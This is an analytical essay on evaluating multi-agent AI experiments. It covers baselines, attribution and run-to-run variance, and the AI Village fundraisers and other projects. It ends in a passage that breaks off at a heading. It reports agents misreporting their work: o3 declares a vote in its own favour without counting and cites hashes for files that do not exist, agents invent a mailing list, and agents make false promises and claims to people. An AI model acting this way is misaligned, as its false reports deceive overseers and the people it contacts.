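# Multi-agent AI experiments with vague goals, and the problem of measuring what the agents accomplish

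## Vague goals and what measuring a group of agents requires

Since 2025, researchers and companies have run experiments in which several AI systems pursue a loosely worded goal, such as raising money for charity, for days or months with little human direction. One of the best documented is the AI Village, a public project whose agents share a group chat and take on a new goal every few weeks. The agents in such experiments produce websites, emails and code, but their success is hard to score. Whether they achieved the goal depends on how one interprets it, and judging whether working as a group helped requires estimating what would have happened if they had not. Much of the vocabulary for describing these problems comes from psychological testing and the evaluation of development aid, where the same problems arose decades earlier.

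### Agents, scaffolds and groups

A language model on its own turns text into text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act in repeated steps. At each step, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses a tool, such as web search or email. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which the model reads at the next step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: the model that reasons, the tool calls it can make, its memory, and the rule for choosing its next action from the history so far.

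The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompt, the tools, the memory and the loop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold. It reports that Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, fixed 63.5% of a set of real software faults in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, so a score measures the pair rather than the model alone.

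A model can read only so much text at once, so in long experiments many scaffolds have the agent summarise its work and start the next session from the summary. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the AI Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that these summaries keep the agent's conclusions but often leave out its doubts about them. An agent's account of what it achieved last week is therefore weak evidence.

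An agent group consists of several agents that share a goal or an environment and can affect one another's work. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a model that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still a single agent, because one loop controls everything. In a group, each agent has its own history and learns about the others' work through messages, shared files or changes in the environment.

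### What makes a goal vague

A goal is vague when its wording leaves open which results count as success, how much is enough, or which means are allowed. For example, "make the neighbourhood greener" would cover planting trees, and perhaps also roof gardens or fewer cars. It sets no minimum, so a single sapling could be enough, and it doesn't rule out writing to every resident twice a day. It also names no judge. The residents, a botanist, the researcher who wrote the prompt and an LLM judge (a language model that grades the agents' work) might each settle these points differently.

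A goal is vague when people can disagree about what would satisfy it, which is a separate problem from being difficult or containing conflicting demands. "Write something nice for the noticeboard" is easy but vague, because two readers can disagree indefinitely about the result. "Prove this theorem" may be too hard for any living mathematician, yet everyone agrees on what a proof would have to establish. "Keep every tree on the street and widen the road by three metres" makes two clear demands that may be impossible to meet together, and measuring both doesn't settle how many trees a metre of road is worth. A goal can also have several of these problems at once, as in "greener, without annoying anyone". The distinction matters when interpreting results, because a poor result on a hard, clear goal is evidence about ability, while a poor score on a vague one may only mean that the agents and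 the scorer read the words differently.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) provides some evidence on how agents handle vague goals. It describes a small model with file tools, a lasting memory file and the ability to set its own tasks. The model followed long, detailed instructions reliably but failed on deliberately ambiguous tasks, sometimes because it gave up early and sometimes because it explored too little. When it had no task from a user, it built a calculator, a password generator and several checkers for perfect squares, which are stock exercises in the text that such models learn from. The model had only about four billion parameters and the observations are qualitative, so I would not assume that today's large models fail in the same way.

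Stronger agents have a different problem with vague goals. Kozobarich argues that agents with open-ended goals have no stable signal for being finished, so they adopt a substitute, which can lead them to produce too much or stop too soon. One of her examples comes from the political scientist Andy Hall, who had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The run would have looked productive if measured by the number of words or amendments, but the agents spent more time debating process than making policy.

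Experimenters could avoid these problems by setting only precise goals, but precise goals have a drawback too. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that developers can train models towards whatever an automatic grader checks.

### Outputs, outcomes and an invented example

Aid evaluators distinguish between what a project produces and the changes that result. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines outputs as the products, capital goods and services that result from an intervention, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. It adds that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work, which is why they are tempting to count. For example, an agent can send 500 emails asking people to plant trees, but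 it doesn't control whether anyone plants one.

Outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe, so evaluators count a proxy that stands in for the outcome. Some targets can't be measured directly. Social scientists call such a target a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with height, which can be measured with a tape. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure.

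Measurement is often weak even when researchers control both the tasks and the scoring. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. About 78% of the articles defined what they intended to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

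In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher assigns two groups of three agents to two similar neighbourhoods, one group to each. The researcher tells both groups to "make the neighbourhood greener" and counts new trees for a year.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trees that residents pledged to plant | 400 | 150 |
| Trees planted | 120 | 140 |
| Trees alive after one year | 90 | 35 |

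Group A leads on pledges and, by more than two to one, on survival, while Group B leads on planting. All three counts are correct. Perhaps Group B handed out saplings just before a dry July, while Group A looked for households willing to water theirs. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the table can choose which group wins, which is a good reason to fix the measure beforehand.

Pledges are closest to what the agents do, and the researcher can count them within a week. Living trees are closer to the outcome, but counting them takes a year, and the count is still a proxy because 90 saplings behind garden walls may leave the street as grey as it was. If several measures capture one construct, their scores should tend to move together, which is called convergent validity. The scores in these rows do not, so either "greener" covers more than one thing or some of the counts are bad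 proxies for it.

None of the rows shows what the agents caused. To estimate that, the researcher needs a baseline. In agent experiments, the more useful kind of baseline is a comparison case, which can be one agent alone, agents that cannot communicate, or no agents at all, although the OECD uses the word for conditions before a project starts. A case with no agents approximates what the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* calls the counterfactual, the situation that might have arisen without the intervention. Suppose a third neighbourhood, similar but without agents, has 30 new living trees after the year because people plant trees anyway. Group A's apparent effect then falls from 90 trees to 60, and Group B's from 35 to 5.

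Attribution then means deciding how much of those 60 trees is due to each agent, to their cooperation, to human help or to circumstances. If a volunteer drove the saplings around and the local paper ran a story, both deserve part of the credit. The OECD definition does not require that an intervention be the only cause of a change. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group uses a separate term, contribution, for effects that are hard to isolate from other causes acting at the same time. For many agent experiments, contribution is probably the most one can claim.

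### Why one run is not enough

A run is one complete execution of an experiment from its starting state. The two groups in the example had one run each, and Group B's may have met bad weather. The usual estimate of how much results vary is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1),

where xᵢ is the result of run i, x̄ the average and n the number of runs. With n = 1 the formula divides zero by zero. A single run gives a result and no information about how far the next result would lie from it, so it cannot separate skill from luck.

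Agents' results vary a lot even when the tasks and setup stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the same 500 software faults. Depending on the configuration, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the faults than the worst. The variation remained even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word. The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

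Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, so most of the luck cancels out, but an experiment with a vague goal usually has only one task. The same study estimated that one agent, given five attempts at each task, would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. On more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another run. A difference that large between Groups A and B would not have been a reason to think one was better.

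Kapoor and colleagues consider long real-world tests unsuitable for comparing the accuracy of different models. A single run can still show that something is possible. If Group A planted 90 trees and kept them alive, with all human help recorded, then agents of that kind can do so at least once. A single failure shows less, because another attempt might have succeeded.

### What a group adds to the problem

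With one agent, the experimenter at least knows who did the work. In Group A, one agent may have built the pledge page, another written to households, and the third kept a spreadsheet that nobody opened, but the totals list the 90 trees only for the group as a whole. The experimenter can find out who sent which email through log analysis, which means reading the record of the agents' actions, messages and reasoning, but not what would have happened without that email or without the agent that kept the spreadsheet. To learn that, the experimenter has to rerun the experiment with the agent removed, and do so several times for the reasons above.

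Agents can also get in each other's way. Kim and colleagues describe a coordination tax. A single agent has access to its whole history, but agents in a group must condense what they know into messages, which lose detail. In their experiments, errors in the agents' working records grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results before merging them, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked them. Kozobarich recounts a study in which agents took part in group discussions containing persuasive false evidence about checkable facts, and later mistook the falsehoods for their own memories. An evaluator who looks only at the final total can't tell how much of the agents' time went into repairing one another's mistakes.

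Another question is whether one agent would have done as well. This is hard to test fairly because a group also makes more calls to the model. If each of K agents acts in T rounds, the group makes about K × T calls where a single agent makes one. Extra calls help even when agents don't communicate, as when a researcher asks a single model the same question five times and takes the most common answer.

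*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, re-examined nine published studies. A group of agents had beaten a single pass by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also sample repeatedly. In one of the studies, debate did better than a single answer but worse than a plain vote. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a vote over five answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

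*PACE* also proposes a rule for such comparisons. Researchers can credit communication with a gain only if the group beats a non-communicating baseline that used at least as many resources, and they can rule out a gain if a non-communicating baseline does equally well with no more resources than the group. Beating a single agent that used fewer resources is therefore little evidence that communication helped.

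Evidence is mixed on whether groups of agents outperform a single agent given similar computing resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that a single agent with the same budget of reasoning text matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked steps, though they expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that two group methods beat repeated sampling by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points with a comparable amount of computing. Results vary much more on longer tasks with tools. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations at matched computing budgets and found that groups ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning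 where each step depends on the last. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent where the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

I think nobody can assume in advance whether a group of agents will help on a new task. There is a theoretical reason to expect more from groups in the open world than on exam questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that when every agent receives only the same prompt, their messages cannot add information about the answer; they can only help the agents make better use of what they already have. In the open world, agents that look in different places learn different things, though they may not share them.

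These comparisons also depend on tasks with an agreed way of scoring, which a vague goal lacks. Suppose one agent, given Group A's whole budget, ends the year with 250 pledges and 95 living trees. The group did better on pledges and slightly worse on trees, so nobody can say whether three agents were worth having until somebody decides what "greener" means.

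## Two charity fundraisers run by the AI Village, 2025 and 2026

The AI Village has twice asked its agents to raise money for charity, with nearly the same instruction each time. The agents raised $1,984 in the spring of 2025, and a more capable set raised $510 in April 2026. Both totals are well documented, and the running dollar total on a donation page makes fundraising seem easier to score than greening a neighbourhood. But so much else changed between the campaigns that the drop is weak evidence of how good the agents were at fundraising.

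### How the Village works

AI Digest, a small organisation that demonstrates and explains AI to a general audience, runs the Village. In mid-2025 it had a team of three and belonged to Sage, an American charity, according to AI Digest's funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did. AI Digest started with four agents, as team member Shoshannah Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap*.

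Each agent has its own Linux computer, an internet connection and a Google account for email and documents. Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that at each step an agent can click, type a command or write to the group chat, and then receives a new screenshot.

After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to add a summary to its memory, and the agent shortens the memory when it grows too long. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so an agent can start a new goal with summaries of its earlier summaries. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes leave out of its memory the fact that it has a Twitter account, and never tweet again.

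Condensing an agent's memory can also distort the notes that remain. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on some discussion threads were repeating themselves, and it made a note to avoid those threads. After it condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", with a long list of forbidden threads. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced the change by comparing the memory file before and after. The agents can check their notes against the Village's searchable history, but Kozobarich found that they rarely return to the records they keep.

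The Village grew from four agents running two hours a day in April 2025 to seven running three hours by the summer and about ten running at least four hours by the end of the year, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. In 2026, Binksmith reports more than 15 agents running four hours each weekday, and Kozobarich reports 27 running eight hours a day. With so many agents, the organisers usually split the chat into two rooms, #best for the most capable model from each leading developer and #rest for the others.

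### The 2025 campaign

The first instruction was "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". This goal is clearer than "make the neighbourhood greener" because the result can be measured in dollars. But it leaves open how much would be enough, which methods are allowed, and whether to subtract costs and gifts that donors would have made anyway.

The four original agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. According to Binksmith's launch post, *Introducing the AI Village*, they compared charities, chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, and had raised $300 after a week. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. The final totals were $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

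Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release, hosted a public question session and posted on a forum for people interested in effective charity. Tekofsky credits it with most of the money. The other agents achieved much less. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot while o1 was still building a reputation there. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for unknown reasons, and its successor, GPT-4.1, wrote incorrect reports about the other agents until the organisers asked it to go to sleep. By the 23rd day, AI Digest had replaced every agent except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer model.

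Any viewer could write in the group chat, and visitors persuaded the agents to play Wordle, plan a trip to Warsaw and write maths exercises in Spanish. Humans also corrected the agents. One told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it had made up the email address it was trying to send a thank-you note to, and the organisers urged the agents to stop writing progress trackers and do something else. Tekofsky says that viewers were also the main source of donations.

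### The 2026 campaign

AI Digest set the task again on 2 April 2026, a year after the first campaign began. *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (AI Digest, 2026) reproduces the message to the agents. In it, AI Digest limited the task to the #best room, because the Village had only four agents the year before, and recommended a well-known charity. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders. The participants were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined late. When the campaign closed after 23 days, 17 donors had given $510, an average of $30.

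The agents produced much more than in 2025. They made a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a quiz and a game about medical supplies. They also wrote guides for donors whose employers match gifts, and a poem that visitors could read once donations reached $500. A language model wrote AI Digest's account of these weeks, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, so the details of who did what are less certain than the total.

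The instruction to raise "as much money as you can" set no target, and the agents supplied their own. Their page on the donation site Every.org showed a goal of $5,000, but in the chat they were celebrating having beaten the previous year's total. They thought that total was $232, the figure on one page belonging to Claude Sonnet. On the thirteenth day Binksmith told them that the real figure was about $2,000. By then they had raised roughly $300, an undisputed amount that beat the $232 but fell well short of both the previous year's real total and the $5,000 goal.

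The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs. In the week before the campaign, they had been talking to agents outside the Village, and they kept posting on websites built for AI agents. Claude Opus joined one such site, ClawPrint, a small blogging platform with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Few of the readers were people, and AI Digest's account mentions no donations from agents, so an evaluator who counted comments would overrate the campaign.

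The agents also worried that people wouldn't trust an appeal from an AI. They pointed donors to official payment links and public receipts, under the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, an agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro (2026) assured readers that agents never touched the money. The concern was reasonable, since strangers ought to check where a donation link leads. But Kozobarich observed that the agents put more effort into building and advertising these checks than into reaching possible donors. They had decided that distrust was the obstacle without testing whether anybody had seen the page and declined to give for that reason.

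### What changed between the two years

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents at one time | 4 | 4, then up to 6 near the end |
| Running time | 30 days, about 2 hours a day | 17 weekdays, 4 hours a day |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | No approval system | Only with the organisers' approval |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
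| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |

Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to people being less excited to follow along, partly because they could no longer join the chat and partly because agents had become ordinary. In April 2025, an AI asking for donations was a curiosity, and a year later many people used agents at work. This explanation is plausible, but it is the organisers' judgement. They don't report asking donors why they gave, or asking the 2025 donors why they didn't return.

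The rule on contacting strangers may matter as much. At the end of 2025, agents told to perform "acts of kindness" sent thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam. Willison, a programmer who investigated one of these emails, wrote on his blog that he totally understood the recipient's rage. After these emails and earlier outreach that contained false claims, AI Digest told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. It later gave them a tool for requesting permission, and Binksmith says that the organisers approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient. A request for money seldom does, so the rule excludes much of what human fundraisers do. The agents also didn't get the tool until the thirteenth day of the campaign, and a fault lost all of that day's requests.

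Agents need no permission to contact other AIs, and sites for AIs were among the few places where they could post freely, so their drift towards AI audiences looks less foolish. They could have made more use of the human channels that remained open, but a low total is partly a result of the permission rule.

Human help decreased but did not stop. A supporter who used the name Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also reported broken links and objected that a thank-you letter generator was misleading. Tekofsky pushed the agents to do something more creative than just posting links. Tekofsky describes the closed chat as showing the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities", but this slightly overstates their autonomy because a volunteer was testing their work.

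The organisers kept the number of agents and the total hours similar, but everything else changed, including the models, the audience, the novelty, the help, the rules and the charity. The $1,474 difference therefore has at least six possible causes, some of which push in opposite directions. Better models may well have raised the total while a smaller audience and stricter rules lowered it by more. Two campaigns are too few to separate these effects. Even if nothing had changed between them, they would provide little evidence of how much of the gap was luck.

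### Dollars per agent-hour

A rate makes the campaigns easier to compare, because it allows for how long the agents worked. It is

r = D / (N × H),

where D is the money raised, N the number of agents and H the hours that each agent ran. For 2025, four agents running two hours a day for 30 days make 240 agent-hours, and $1,984 / 240 is about $8.27. The hours are approximate. AI Digest lists 66 "agent hours" for that campaign on its timeline, but it seems to count hours on the clock, since it gives 15 for a five-day week in which seven agents ran three hours a day. Multiplying 66 by four agents gives 264 agent-hours and a rate of $7.52.

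AI Digest lists 93 hours for the 2026 campaign. That figure probably includes weekends when the agents weren't running, because the campaign covered only 17 weekdays, or 68 hours at four hours a day. With four agents, the campaign raised $1.88 per agent-hour over 68 hours, or $1.37 over 93. Counting the two agents that joined late would lower these rates slightly. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, an early post by gemini-3-1-pro, one of the agents, credits the whole Village with the campaign. Counting twelve agents over 68 hours would lower the rate to 63 cents, but four is the better count because the organisers limited the task to one room.

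The rate fell to between a quarter and a sixth of its 2025 level on any of the four-agent figures. It counts every agent-hour equally, including those when GPT-4o was inactive, and leaves out the cost of running the agents. In 2025 Kokotajlo put that cost at $400,000 a year for four agents running around the clock, or about $11.40 per agent-hour. At that price, the first campaign used about $2,700 of computing, plus staff pay, to raise $1,984.

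The cost of the second campaign is harder to estimate. Binksmith gives a running cost of about $10,000 a month for the whole Village. If that cost is split equally among 15 agents, the four agents' share for 17 weekdays, out of about 22 in a month, would be roughly $2,100, about four times what they raised. Their real share was probably higher, because the agents in #best use the most capable models, which tend to be the most expensive. A charity could not raise money this way for long, but AI Digest is paying to find out what agents do, and the instruction included nothing about making a profit.

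Another omission is why people gave. Several donors in 2026 left messages for the agents on the Every.org page. One told them "You guys are precious!!", and another congratulated them on their anniversary and attached a poem. These donors appear to have been rewarding the agents for existing, or for being entertaining, as much as responding to an argument about medical care. Their money is just as useful to Doctors Without Borders, but it is weaker evidence of fundraising skill, because the same pitch from an unknown person with no live stream might have raised nothing.

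Some of the donors would also have given to charity anyway. If, for illustration, $1,000 of the 2025 total would have gone to some charity without the agents, then the agents added $984, or $4.10 per agent-hour. Subtracting the cost of computing makes that amount negative. The total could also be too low, if people read about the campaign and gave directly to the charity. Nobody measured either effect. A donation link beside the Village's live stream during an unrelated goal, with no agent promoting it, would have provided a useful baseline by showing how much the audience gives for the pleasure of watching.

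### Existence proofs and field observation

AI Digest doesn't claim to have measured fundraising ability. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs, examples showing that agents can do something at least once, and warns that another run might turn out entirely differently. In her account of the second fundraiser, she compares the work to anthropology, because observers watch how the agents behave among real people and websites but can't isolate causes. She adds that nobody can repeat the experiment cleanly, because the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened and the world has changed since.

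The review lists four limits. The first is that each model has only one copy in the Village, with one memory, so observers can't separate the model's tendencies from that copy's history. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded so many interface errors that it came to assume its next misclick would be a software fault too, which a fresh copy might not have done. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best fundraiser of 2025, may have been the strongest model, but it was also the only agent to stay for the whole campaign, and it controlled the Twitter account and the first donation page.

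The general-purpose scaffold is another limit, because a model may do better with tools designed for the job. AI Digest partly checked this by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The organisers noticed no major difference between the copies in four months. This makes it less likely that the Village's software was holding the agents back badly, but it is an informal impression of one model and doesn't show what a scaffold made for fundraising could do.

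The agents also work largely by looking at screenshots and clicking, which early models did poorly. In the first campaign, several of them repeatedly typed an email's subject into the recipient field, according to AI Digest. An agent sending email through a direct software connection would not have had this problem, so the 2025 total partly reflects how well the agents could fill in a form.

The last limit is that agents interfere with one another, and a strong agent may do better alone. Tekofsky says that in a few reruns of Village goals, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. Kokotajlo worries that interference and an unfamiliar scaffold may make the Village's results systematically understate what the models can do. If he is right, the Village's successes are stronger evidence about the models' abilities than its failures are.

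If the results are existence proofs, the fall from $1,984 to $510 doesn't show that agents got worse. That is a fair defence, but it also means that a rise to $5,000 would not have shown that they got better. Tekofsky concludes that agents improved substantially during 2025. Her better evidence is the change in their behaviour over many goals, such as inventing fewer resources and abandoning fewer tasks, though the Village's rules and hours also changed during those months.

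### Critics and supporters

Kokotajlo (2025) makes the strongest case for the Village in *My pitch for the AI Village*. He calls it a "qualitative benchmark" and compares it with a series of pictures that successive versions of Midjourney, an image generator, made from the same prompt. Anyone can see the improvement in those pictures without a score. The repeated fundraiser is the closest the Village has come to such a series, but the comparison is imperfect because the money raised depends on the donors as well as on the prompt and the models.

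Kokotajlo suggested that AI safety funders spend about $4 million a year on the Village, and he gave $100,000 himself. Several readers objected in the comments. One thought the Village was just one of many explorations of model behaviour and that 4% of the field's spending was clearly too much. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from it over the next few years as from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

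That reply is a forecast. The organisers' more substantial answer is that ordinary benchmarks give agents narrow tasks in controlled settings, so they don't show what agents do with an open-ended goal and internet access. Kokotajlo adds that in the Village nobody breaks the problem into steps for the agents, and that the agents can recruit people to help. The 2026 campaign gives this answer some support, since a test with a fixed target and audience would have kept the agents from adopting the wrong target or directing their effort at other agents. The fundraisers don't show whether such observations are worth millions of dollars.

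Another commenter complained that people already involved in AI safety were helping the agents too readily. The commenter's group had declined to host a Village event at its venue, partly because this would have felt fake, and wanted to see whether the agents could succeed with cold emails to people who had never heard of them. An organiser mostly agreed and said AI Digest was trying out a closed chat. He also argued that asking sympathetic people for help is a sensible strategy, so it would be informative if the agents thought of it themselves. By 2026 the chat was closed, which removed much of the insider help, but the approval rule blocked most cold emails, so the second campaign did not provide the test the commenter had asked for.

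Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 to the AI Village through the funding site Manifund, thought the project should be treated as science more than as public communication. In a comment on AI Digest's application, he said it was unclear what to learn from the Village so far, because he didn't know how far to trust the set-up and "the effective sample size is tiny". AI Digest has since released more than a year of agent transcripts to researchers, which lets outsiders check who did what in each campaign and how often the agents tried to reach a human donor. But there is still only one run of each fundraiser.

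## An event, a human-subjects study and an anti-poverty campaign

Donors to the two fundraisers paid through pages that the agents did not control, so the totals did not depend on what the agents believed. Three other AI Village projects of 2025 had no such running total. The agents tracked their progress mainly through their own messages and notes, and in all three projects they came to believe in successes that had not happened.

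### A reading in the park

After the first fundraiser, AI Digest let the agents choose their next goal, and they wanted to write an interactive story. When the organisers hinted that this was a modest ambition for a team of leading models, the agents added an idea from Twitter. The resulting goal is also the title of AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a day-by-day account written by a language model. The goal gives an exact number of people but doesn't define "celebrate" or specify whether friends of the organisers count as much as strangers. It was presumably meant to test whether agents could draw a crowd to something they had made.

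AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story aloud, puts the audience at "20-odd" people in one passage of *PRIMARY HOPE* and about 25 in another. By any of these counts, the agents reached at most a quarter of their target. Tekofsky still lists the event among the real-world goals that the agents "completed" in 2025, and gives the attendance without the target.

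A head count also doesn't show who brought the guests. Schiavo offered to help only the day before, after seeing a tweet about the event. She recalls that the audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. The agents wrote the story, the slides, the sign-up form and the tweets. Humans supplied the live stream and taught the agents to paste links instead of retyping them. The agents had sent eight emails in 26 days looking for a venue when the organisers ended the search by telling them to pick a park.

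The mistake that wasted the most time began when o3, the OpenAI model in charge of finding the venue, told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with "93" in its name. Soon all four agents had the list recorded in their memories as a fact, and they searched for it for four days. During the search, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox but found only the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

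Several viewers told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking. Binksmith finally explained that one agent had probably made it up and the others had then recorded it. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours. For four agents, that is over 32 agent-hours, about a sixth of their total for the project.

The agents could have settled the matter in a minute by opening the list of responses to the real sign-up form, which they owned. Instead, they spent days looking for 93 people who did not exist. When Claude Opus 4 opened the list two days before the event, it found eight genuine sign-ups.

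Four agents agreed about the list, but all of them were relying on the same message from o3, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Kozobarich describes a Village incident, possibly this one, in which agents took a human's correction for gaslighting because their logs showed that they had searched for the missing document, although those logs were not evidence about the document itself.

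Agents can check one another's claims if they consult the original evidence. During the same project, viewers voted on whether o3 should remain leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, as Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*.

Even genuine sign-ups don't reliably indicate how many guests will come. In June 2026 AI Digest told a newer group of agents to "Organize an event!", with a budget of $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). Sign-ups were nearly five times the attendance in 2026, whereas the eight that Claude found in 2025 were about a third of that year's attendance. The 2026 goal also left out the target, so nobody can say whether 15 guests were enough.

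### A study with no comparison

In September 2025 the agents received the goal *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, which is again the title of AI Digest's record. The goal lists three activities but doesn't require a finding, so a study that discovers nothing could satisfy it. But people run experiments to answer questions, and the agents chose a reasonable one: how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations.

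The agents planned to vary three features of the AI, two with three settings each and one with two, for a total of 18 conditions (3 × 3 × 2). With five scenarios per condition, they needed 90 versions of the material. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that the study required 126 participants, or seven per condition. The early plans included in-person sessions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms and time slots for them, although none of the agents had a physical body or a budget.

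The organisers intervened several times. They told the agents to plan something they could do with a computer, and to stop promising participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that they couldn't provide. They also upgraded the survey account, which was limited to ten responses, and suggested recruiting through Twitter, email and human helpers. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that the methods that worked best came from those suggestions. Most other websites blocked the agents, often by asking them to prove they were not robots. After two weeks, and partly because of the organisers' help, the agents had 39 responses, less than a third of what they needed.

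Then Claude Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no record of which condition each participant had been in. The survey had asked for the last digit of people's birth year, which the agents meant to use to assign conditions at random. But nobody had built the step that did the assigning, so there were no conditions to compare.

The effect that the agents wanted to measure is a difference between two averages,

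effect = ȳ_A − ȳ_B,

where ȳ_A is the average trust among people who met an AI with personality A, and ȳ_B is the average among similar people who met personality B. Suppose the 39 participants had rated their trust at 5 out of 7. If a colder personality would also have scored 5, then personality made no difference, and if it would have scored 3, the difference was large. The survey would have produced the same 5 in both cases. With 39,000 responses, the agents would have known one average very precisely and still had nothing to subtract from it. Sorting the answers by birth digit afterwards doesn't help either, because those groups had all seen the same thing.

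Recruiting too few people was a separate and milder fault. If the assignment to conditions had worked, the agents would have had about two participants per condition, but they could have combined conditions to compare the two settings of one feature, with roughly 20 people in each group. By the usual conventions, a comparison of that size has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, against 0.5 with all 126 participants. That would have been a weak study. Because the assignment failed, the responses describe only the people who gave them, who were mostly men aged 25 to 34 with degrees.

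Tekofsky concludes, partly as a joke, that the agents ran the experiment successfully, "just without the experimental condition". She points out that students make similar mistakes in their first studies. This is fair, but a student usually has a supervisor who checks the survey before it goes out.

The agents had a good chance to find the fault themselves. Three of them filled in the survey as a pilot, and Claude Opus 4.1 concluded from the results that the sample was biased, because all three participants were young and had preferred not to state their gender. If it had run the planned analysis on those three rows, it would have noticed that the data had no column for the experimental condition. A human reviewer could have caught the error earlier by taking the survey twice with different birth digits and seeing the same questions both times.

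Such checks matter more as newer agents produce research that looks more complete. In May 2026 the Village's goal was to "Perform novel research!", and AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) credits the agents with several findings, including that an AI judge's preference for its own work depends on which model is judging. A model wrote this summary of the agents' conclusions, so it doesn't settle whether the findings are correct.

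R&D World describes an experiment in which agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a $3,000 budget to work on the central questions of unpublished conference papers. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, citing weak experimental design among other faults. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be strict with a rival treatment of their own question. But authors know where such a study is likely to go wrong, and they don't depend on the agents' account of their work.

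### From a polite refusal to 100 million people

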